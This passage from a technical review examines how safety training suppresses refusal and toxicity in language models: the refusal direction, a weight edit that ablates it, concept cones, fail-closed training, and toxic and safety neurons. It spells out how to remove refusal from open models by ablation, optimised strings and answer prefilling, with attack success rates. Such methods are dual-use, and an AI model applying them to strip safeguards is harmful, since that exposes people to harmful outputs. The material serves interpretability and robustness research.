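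When the encoder could learn as fast as the rest of the network during suppression, restoring the bias left AUROC at 0.501. The encoder had shrunk B's contribution to about a hundredth of its former size. Samanta and colleagues traced much of this shrinkage to training on the other 15 outputs. When they took models that had already been through suppression, let the encoder change, and trained only those 15 outputs, B's contribution shrank almost as much, although nothing now penalised B's own output. B's contribution did not shrink when they set B to zero in the training inputs. B was independent of the other features, so in a space shared by all 16 it acted as noise in the other outputs, and training reduced it.

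Even then, some of the information remained. A linear probe performed close to chance, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced the classifier's AUROC to chance.

### From small models to large ones

The finding most likely to carry over to large models is that abilities survive fine-tuning that seems to remove them. It held for compiled programs, grammar models and story models, and it fits with how quickly abilities return in large models. The evidence that a small part of the model hides these abilities comes from fewer kinds of model. Researchers removed a few weights or neurons only in the compiled and grammar models, and mostly when a shortcut or a low learning rate meant a small change was enough.

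One reason to expect wrappers in large models is that developers usually fine-tune at learning rates well below those of pretraining, as in the experiments that produced wrappers. But the compiled sorting model lost its ability at learning rates that left the counting model's ability intact, and there is no way to tell in advance which of a large model's abilities would be lost as easily as sorting.

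The autoencoder result gives a more specific reason for caution, because the one-number repair worked best when training could not change the encoder. Unlearning usually does change the layers that form a language model's internal states. RMU, for example, retrains some of the lower ones. If large models behaved like the autoencoder, restoring one late component should often fail even where some of the knowledge remains. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that they do, and knowledge in a language model is rarely as independent of everything around it as B was. Researchers have to test large models directly to find out whether unlearning leaves neurons that hide knowledge.

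Premise 4 is also untested in the small models. Jain and colleagues did not check whether reverse fine-tuning had switched off the same neurons that they pruned. They could have tested this with little compute by copying those neurons' old weights back into a retrained model of this size.

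## The refusal direction

In large chat models, the best-known candidate for a suppression component is a single direction in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models as ordinary assistants that refuse harmful requests, without intending them to contain a removable part.

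### Finding the direction

The method starts with 128 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. The model's chat template adds a few fixed tokens between the request and the answer. At these positions, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't yet generated any of the answer. The token at each position is the same for every request, so any difference in the activations there must come from earlier tokens.

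For every layer l and template position i, the researchers average the activations over each set of requests and subtract:

r(i, l) = mean over harmful requests − mean over harmless requests

Subtracting the two averages cancels what the sets have in common. If activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0). A model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160 candidate vectors, one for each layer and token position.

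Each candidate reflects every difference between the two sets of requests, including their subject matter and wording as well as the model's preparation to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind. They chose the vector whose ablation most reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening, such as the word "I". Adding the vector also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words of a refusal.

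### Ablation as a change to the weights

A single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction r at every layer and token position while the model runs. The residual stream is a sum, so if the edit leaves none of its terms with a component along r, the stream has none either.

Each term comes from a matrix W that writes into the stream. With r as a unit vector, the edit replaces W with

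W' = W − r rᵀW

For any input a, the new output is W'a = Wa − r(r·Wa), which is the old output with its part along r removed. (Any constant that the component adds needs the same correction.) For example, let r be (0.6, 0.8) again, with a token's initial vector equal to (1, 0) and a head that adds (1, 1). Ablating the sum, (2, 1), gives (0.8, −0.6). Editing the weights changes the two terms to (0.64, −0.48) and (0.16, −0.12), which also add up to (0.8, −0.6). The next layer receives the same input in both cases, so the two methods are equivalent throughout the network.

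The edit is small, because one vector specifies it and each matrix changes only by a rank-one correction. But it changes every matrix that writes into the residual stream, from the first layer to the last, so locating a direction doesn't narrow refusal down to a particular layer or group of weights.

### Ablation and addition in chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They checked for common refusal phrases and used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation sharply reduced refusal and produced unsafe answers in all 13 models. To test the reverse, they added the vector at a single layer while giving the models 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models refused most of them.

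Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated both tests on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, with 100 requests of each kind. They also tried directions computed in the same way from two related models: the base model, which has had only pretraining, and a version with supervised fine-tuning alone. They counted answers that opened with a refusal phrase:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
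|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The last row is a useful control. Du and colleagues extracted and selected the base model's direction by the same procedure, but ablating it hardly changed refusal in the Instruct model. Ablating just any direction found this way is therefore not enough to produce the effect of ablating the Instruct model's own direction.

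Ablation had little effect on general benchmarks. In Llama-3 70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Arditi and colleagues found changes larger than statistical noise on such tests only in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in every model, by 2.3 points in Llama-3 70B. The team noted that some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

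A more serious exception appeared when the researchers used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They applied the weight edit to six models and measured attack success on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench:

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
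| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The edited Llama-2 models could apparently still refuse by following an explicit instruction. If so, the direction is necessary for much of the refusal these models learned in training, but not for every refusal they can produce.

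Du and colleagues report another exception. In the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the model's own direction lowered refusal only from 99% to 79%, although adding it to harmless requests raised refusal from 1% to 100%. The selection step may have picked a poor direction, or supervised fine-tuning may spread refusal over more of the network than the full training process does. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) give some support for the second explanation in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the models compute refusal.

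In both tests, the researchers set the activation along the direction themselves, so the tests don't show whether it also varies with refusal when nobody intervenes. Arditi and colleagues examined this in Qwen 1.8B by appending a string of text to harmful requests that made the model comply with them. The string reduced the activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction, although the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

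How closely a model's activations align with the refusal direction also depends on the format of the question. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the WMDP questions with and without their four answer options. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the questions that the model usually refused to answer in words, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 without options and below 0.04 with them, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. With options, the model almost never refused, and it chose the right letter about as often on these questions as on those it answered in words. The difference in similarity was much smaller in Qwen3-8B.

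Removing the direction from the multiple-choice runs barely changed the letter probabilities. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the direction carries a safety signal rather than the content of the answer. This test is fairly weak, because those runs contained little of the direction to begin with. The benchmark scores of the ablated models are stronger evidence that knowledge is stored outside the direction.

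The weak claim is therefore well supported for refusal. Subtracting one direction can't add the knowledge in a harmful answer, so that knowledge must have survived safety training (premise 1). The direction is identifiable (premise 2), and ablating it is usually enough to restore the ability (premise 3), even if other directions can also control refusal. Neither test involves re-fine-tuning, so premises 4 and 5 remain open. Fine-tuning might shrink the activation along the direction, rotate the direction, or bypass it.

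### Refusal before safety training

Some base models refuse many harmful requests before any safety training, although the usual account is that safety training adds the suppression component to a model that previously answered everything. Arditi and colleagues also described refusal as something that models develop only during fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models and their chat versions 100 harmful requests each, in a format that marked the turns of a user and an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

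In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat version's refusal direction worked in both tests. The addition test alone shows only that a base model's later layers turn this direction into a refusal when it is added. The ablation test shows that the base model also produces the direction by itself, because removing it almost eliminated the refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism these two models already had.

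The "base" models may have had some of the training that the comparison was meant to exclude. Web text from after November 2022 can contain refusals by ChatGPT, and developers increasingly filter their pretraining data or add synthetic text to it. A commenter on the post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by Qwen1.5 models, and suspected that Qwen1.5's data had the same kind of mixture.

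The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half the harmful requests, often curtly or by claiming not to understand. Adding a refusal direction increased its refusals, but ablating the direction didn't remove them. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablating Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Chat training seems to have created a largely new refusal mechanism, although Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1's generally lower capability might explain the difference.

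Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for newer models. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both trained versions, and it had almost no effect on the Instruct model. They also found limited transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had successfully transferred the direction from chat to base. These results are compatible, because training could keep an old route to refusal and add stronger ones that don't depend on the base model's direction.

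A low similarity is also ambiguous because the direction computed from a base model may be a poor estimate of the model's refusal mechanism, if it has one. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of harmful requests before further training, and ablating its own direction reduced this only to 17%. Adding that direction to the supervised version still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction has some connection to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also reports a weak precursor. The directions before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining, were about twice as similar as expected by chance, and the paper describes the final direction as substantially a product of post-training.

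Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measure refusal in terms of words, so they don't have to match directions between models. At each layer they pass the residual stream through the model's final matrix, as if the computation had ended there. They then take the log of the ratio of the total probability of refusal words to that of compliance words. They count the change in this number when an MLP adds its output as that MLP's contribution to refusal. The final score is the average contribution for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, summed over all layers.

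The MLP score was higher after post-training in all 18 models compared. Probes could already tell harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this. This suggests that post-training mainly changes the step from recognising harm to refusing. The scores of the post-trained models also depend heavily on when they are measured. In six models that reason before they answer, the MLPs wrote little refusal during the reasoning and a great deal just before the first word of the answer.

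The main comparison used chat templates for the post-trained models only, which could account for part of the increase. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both members of six pairs exactly the same plain text:

| Model | MLP score, base | MLP score, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 |
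| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 |

The scores are logarithms. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs typically raised the ratio of refusal words to compliance words about three times as much for harmful requests as for harmless ones. In the Instruct version, the factor was nearly 480. This large increase fits the new direction that Du and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B changed far less, which fits the existing mechanism that Kissane and colleagues found in it. Training probably strengthens a mechanism in some models and mostly builds one in others.

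The base scores may overstate how specialised the early mechanism was. Across the 18 pairs, the base models' MLPs pushed towards refusal words only 1.1 times as strongly as towards comparable sets of other words, compared with 4.2 times after post-training. With chat templates, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the positive MLP writing after post-training, up from 23% before. With identical text, however, that share rose in only two of the six pairs, so the evidence that training moves refusal into the late layers is much weaker than the evidence that it increases the total.

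To check that this writing affects behaviour, Weng and colleagues copied the outputs of several attention layers from harmful requests into runs on matched harmless ones. In Gemma-4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100, then fell back to 16 when the team also reset four later MLPs to their original outputs. Resetting these MLPs blocked 82% of the shift towards refusal words, but resetting four later MLPs chosen at random blocked 74%. The selection mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where the selected MLPs blocked 65% of the shift and the random ones 30%. Copying attention outputs had no such effect in Qwen3.5-9B. In the models where the test worked, several MLPs evidently contribute to refusal, as one would expect if the refusal direction combines contributions from many layers.

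Like the earlier comparison of Llama-2 models, these comparisons don't isolate safety training from the rest of post-training. But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while the Instruct version refused 1% after ablation. Ablation therefore removed more refusals than undoing post-training would have, including some that the base model would have given. If every answer without a refusal phrase counts as compliance, the gap recovered is (99 − 2) / (79 − 2), or 126%.

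## Whether refusal is one component or several

One direction is usually enough to control refusal, but others might also work. A difference of means gives only one vector for each layer and token position, so it can't reveal several directions in the same place. Researchers who used other search methods found more directions.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a random vector so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the resulting directions worked about as well as ablating the difference of means and did less damage to other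 performance. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference of means, but only to 56.7 with the optimised direction. Some of the harm that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark therefore probably came from content in the difference of means that was unrelated to refusal.

The team then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

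r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

met the same goals. These combinations form what they call a concept cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

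A single mechanism that compares one sum with one threshold can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose the later layers trigger refusal whenever the activations along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 6, and a harmful request produces 4 along each. Ablating either direction leaves a sum of 4, so the model complies. Ablating the direction halfway between them leaves 0, and ablating any other direction in the cone leaves something between 0 and 4. Adding 8 along any direction in the cone to a harmless request's activations raises the sum above 6, so the model refuses. Every direction in the cone therefore passes both the ablation and addition tests, even though refusal depends on only one quantity.

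This toy model also suggests why large cones work less well. If five perpendicular directions each supplied a fifth of the same total of 8, ablating one would leave 6.4, and the model would still refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that directions at the edges of a cone tend to fail first.

### Independence under intervention

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but it can weaken the other in later layers because those layers are non-linear. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other later in the network.

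They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They searched for a direction nearly independent of the difference of means, then for another independent of both, and so on. Ablating each one produced more harmful answers than ablating a random vector, though the later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of means. Ablating differences of means from several layers at once didn't produce a similar improvement.

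These results count against the simplest account, in which later layers read only the difference of means. They are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Random vectors are a weak control for an optimised direction, as Wang and Veitch showed with their edits to attention heads. The team also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the difference of means. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

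A learned direction might also work through a pathway that the model never normally uses. To check this, the team optimised strings of text to reduce activation along the first independent direction in Gemma 2 2B when added to harmful requests. With these strings, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Text input alone can evidently change activation along this direction. But they also optimised the strings to make the model agree, so the direction may not account for all of the effect.

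### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

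They computed each category's direction as a difference of means from 32 requests of each kind. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling error can't explain such differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.95. Most categories also shared a pool of harmless prompts, which should make their directions more alike. But each direction reflects the subject matter of its prompts, so a low similarity between two categories doesn't show that the model refuses them by different mechanisms.

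Steering produced much less variety. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, so weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of those it should answer. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 for nearly the same result, 100% and 66%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control on whether the model refuses.

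The directions did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. Under strong steering along the "person" direction, all of Gemma's refusals referred to its own limitations, while the safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where safety was the most common reason even under the "person" direction.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing one safety direction from Gemma ended all refusals in the tests for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, but 34% to 45% of refusals remained in the four categories unrelated to safety. Further tests on a common pool of refused requests show that the choice of prompts matters too. The table gives the share of refusals that ablation removed:

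| Prompts used to compute the direction | Gemma-2-9B, safety and policy | Gemma-2-9B, other | Qwen-7B, safety and policy | Qwen-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety sample | 2.5% | 0% | 7.6% | 23.0% |
| Another safety sample | 95.7% | 25.0% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Mix of all categories, average of five draws | 57.4% | 16.2% | 36.7% | 31.4% |

Joad and colleagues found that most single-category directions performed poorly and mixed ones did better, which they take as evidence of a shared component that a single category captures badly. But both safety samples came from the same dataset, and the direction from one of them beat the average mix in both models. A direction that fails under ablation may therefore be a poor estimate rather than a sign of a separate mechanism. Poor estimation is less able to explain the gap between safety refusals and the rest, at least in Gemma, where the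 gap persisted with the best directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen-7B.

### Shared and specialised features

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

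Most versions also add a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature, and d is the direction it contributes to the activation. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept, but training doesn't guarantee this.

The sparse autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, the team ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. The average direction of the top ten features was enough to steer Gemma towards refusal, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

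They then compared the top 1,000 features across categories. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, which the team interprets as a shared core. Other features seemed more specialised, such as those for requests to draw a picture or predict an exact future event. The core may be smaller than 893 features. Only a few features are active at any one token, so lists of 1,000 could include many that rarely respond to either kind of prompt. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model sometimes described the same feature quite differently depending on the dataset. The steering result is better evidence that the categories share a route to refusal, because it doesn't depend on the labels or on such long lists.

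### Recognising harm and refusing

Some of the variety may come from an earlier step, in which the model detects that a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the chat template's closing tokens. They had noticed that models refuse the same instruction far less when those closing tokens are missing.

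Researchers can't separate harmfulness from refusal using only requests that the model handles correctly, because the harmful ones are also the ones it refuses. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests still grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

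The team computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't distinguish them. To separate them, the team asked the model whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that classifies the request as harmful then has to answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, and one that classifies it as harmless has to answer "No", which sounds like a refusal.

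For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the second result doesn't show that the model still represented the request as harmless. In the team's example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so it can apparently force that word even when the model represents the request as harmful. In a discussion under the team's summary of the work, one of the researchers described the refusal direction as eliciting refusal words rather than representing a decision to decline.

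The same summary reports that harmfulness directions vary by type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the high similarities that Joad and colleagues found among several safety categories near the start of the answer. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a related separation across languages, where models complied with some translated requests even though probes could still detect the harm.

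Recognition of harm seems to start before safety training, as Weng and colleagues' probes indicated. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* extracted directions from successive versions of one model during training. Directions from late pretraining could already steer the finished chat model modestly, and those from post-training steered it much more strongly.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which had little effect on the models' internal recognition of harm, according to the conference abstract. Cao and colleagues report a similar result for benign fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' project page adds that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the internal signals of refusal either. If so, the training must have prevented refusal at a later point or in a way that this measure misses, since the models' behaviour had changed. That would be evidence against premise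 4, that re-fine-tuning works by disabling the same component as ablation.

### Training that spreads refusal

A model with several refusal directions is still fragile if removing any one of them stops it from refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such a model fail-open, because it allows the harmful answer when part of the safeguard fails. The toy model above is fail-open because it needs both directions to pass the threshold. Coalson and Hong tried to train models in which either direction alone would be enough for refusal.

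Their method repeats three steps. They find a refusal direction by gradient descent, remove it and all the directions found earlier from the model's activations, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the removal is

h' = h − QQᵀh,

the version of directional ablation for several directions at once. A second training term keeps answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. They ran ten rounds and chose the best version by its performance on separate prompts.

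To test the result, they ablated either a difference of means or a direction found by gradient descent and measured the share of harmful answers to 200 requests:

| Model | Difference of means, before | Difference of means, after | Optimised direction, before | Optimised direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 1.5% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 0% | 93.0% | 17.0% |
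| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 0% | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 0% | 44.0% | 0% |

Refusing more prompts of every kind would also produce low numbers here, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation in Llama 3 8B. The model still answered 92% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 98% before. A rival defence, which trains against disturbances to the model's input vectors, made the same model about as resistant to ablation, but the model then answered only 18% of these prompts.

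In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a variant where each training round had removed only the newest direction, the same procedure raised the rate to 97%. The variant also had several directions that could induce refusal, so having several is not enough to make a model robust, and it has to learn to refuse without the earlier ones.

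The 1% is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the model had been trained to refuse under almost exactly these conditions. The optimised direction in the table is a harder test, and it produced 17% harmful answers in the same model, more than removing all ten training directions together. The search evidently found a weakness that the training had missed. The last five training directions were also barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that part of the model's refusal may have moved into non-linear operations, which a search for directions wouldn't find.

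Even after this training, Llama 3 8B produced harmful content in more than 83% of cases when the researchers supplied the first few words of an agreeable answer. The training had made refusal less dependent on any one direction, but the model still relied heavily on refusing at the start of its answer. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models gave harmful answers in no more than 5.5% of cases on the same test.

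The existence of a single direction that can switch off nearly all refusal is therefore partly a result of current training methods, since models can learn to refuse without one and remain useful. It is less clear whether training can remove every small component whose loss would stop refusal, because these tests cover only the components researchers knew how to look for.

### What the component can mean

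Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the refusal direction is a bottleneck. Different parts of the network can detect different kinds of harm or missing information, then pass their results through a few directions that later layers read. Ablating those directions blocks many mechanisms at once. This would explain why the category directions differ but steer in much the same way, and why a cone of directions can control one decision. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi) reports single neurons that gate refusal in seven models, so the bottleneck may be narrower still in a few cases.

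Such a bottleneck is still a suppression component, because ablating it stops most safety refusals. But it isn't always the only route to refusal, since some refusals remained in Gemma after ablation.

The bottleneck is also only part of what safety training produced. Training may have made the model better at recognizing harm, connected that recognition to refusal, and taught the model to give different reasons for declining. Further fine-tuning could weaken any of these and leave the bottleneck intact but with little signal passing through it.

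## Neurons and attention heads that carry safety training

Researchers can't tell from the refusal direction which neurons and attention heads safety training changed. Toxicity (insults, slurs and swearing) is a convenient test case because they can identify the neurons that promote it by the words those neurons make more likely.

### Toxic neurons and a distributed offset

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model with about 98,000 MLP neurons. They trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic comments from others and used its weights as a toxicity direction. They looked for neurons whose output vectors point in a similar direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative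 prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score to 0.208. It hardly changed the weights of the toxic neurons, but their activations fell. A neuron's activation n depends on how far the residual stream x points along the neuron's input vector k:

n = f(k·x)

where f is the non-linear function. DPO had shifted the residual stream by a small offset δ, so f now received k·x + k·δ. If k·x is 2 and k·δ is −3, the neuron receives −1 and adds almost nothing to the stream, although its own weights are the same as before.

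The offset came from tiny changes to the output vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, because GPT-2's non-linear function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the change. For example, a shift of −0.5 in an output vector, multiplied by an activation of −0.1, adds 0.05 to the residual stream.

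To undo the training, Lee and colleagues scaled up the input vectors of seven toxic neurons, so that the neurons responded more strongly to the same residual stream. This reversed 102% of the reduction in toxicity from training, raising toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

The seven neurons are part of the ability to produce toxic text, not what suppressed it. Scaling them up strengthened that ability until it outweighed the offset, which was still there. A small edit can therefore revive an ability even when its suppression extends across much of the network, so this result doesn't show that a small component is responsible for the suppression.

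Lee and colleagues contrast the small changes that DPO spreads across the model with the localized wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models. They suspect that DPO changes the model this way because it penalises large departures from the starting model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 Medium and three larger models with DPO and recorded every neuron's average activation afterwards. They then set chosen neurons in the original models to those averages. Patching the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most toxic reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

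To find the rest, the team estimated each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction by multiplying its activation by the component of its output vector in that direction. DPO lowered this contribution in slightly more than half of all MLP neurons and raised it in the others. The contribution can fall even if a neuron's output vector points away from toxicity. For example, a neuron with an output of −1 along the direction and an activation of −0.2 contributes +0.2, and raising its activation to −0.1 lowers its contribution to +0.1.

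Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with lower contributions into four groups, according to whether the output vector was toxic or anti-toxic and whether the activation had been positive or negative. They patched the groups one after another. Their scores imply these shares of DPO's total reduction in toxicity:

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
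| 256 most toxic | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Toxic, positive activation | 41.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Also anti-toxic, negative | 98.2% | 12.2% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Also toxic, negative | 104.8% | 41.2% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| All four groups | 121.2% | 85.5% | 93.8% | 116.8% |

Neurons interact, so each group's contribution probably depends on the order of patching. Totals above 100% are unsurprising because the four groups leave out every neuron that DPO had pushed towards toxicity. The patches also made the text slightly worse on one measure of quality. Even so, the results in the table are hard to explain with only a few neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four groups contain about 240,000 neurons, just over half of the total.

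The two studies are compatible. Turning up seven toxic neurons was enough to bring toxicity back in GPT-2, but turning down 256 of them reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. Protecting only the toxic neurons during later training would therefore leave most of the suppression open to being undone.

A single direction reproduces much more of DPO's toxicity reduction than a few hundred neurons do. Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity direction from the last layer of each original model and obtained between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction, although Llama's text quality suffered. Many small changes across the network can add up to a simple shift in the residual stream, so one direction can describe a suppression that is spread over a very large number of neurons.

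### Neurons that change during alignment

Toxicity is narrower than safety, and no short list of words identifies a neuron that helps a model decline a request. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead compared models before and after safety training. They started with Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and trained each to follow instructions and then, with DPO, to prefer harmless answers. Both rounds of training only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons and left the neurons' weights unchanged, so each neuron had an exact counterpart in the later model.

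Both versions of a model read the same prompts and answers, and each neuron received a change score, the root mean square of the difference between its two activations:

change score = √(mean of (activation before − activation after)²)

A neuron with a high score behaves differently after alignment, but the difference may not matter for safety. To test whether it does, the team patched the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons while the unaligned model wrote its answer. At each token, they ran the aligned model on the text so far, copied the activations of these neurons into the unaligned model, and let it choose the next token. A separate model scored the safety of the finished answers.

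Chen and colleagues report that patching about 5% of the neurons restores over 90% of the aligned model's safety. That figure seems to compare final scores, and some of the shares are lower when measured against the improvement that DPO had made. The table gives them for BeaverTails and HarmBench, two collections of harmful prompts:

| Model | Neurons patched | Improvement restored, BeaverTails | Improvement restored, HarmBench |
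|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% |

Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect, so the effect depends on which neurons are patched. Repeating the training with five random seeds produced sets of selected neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

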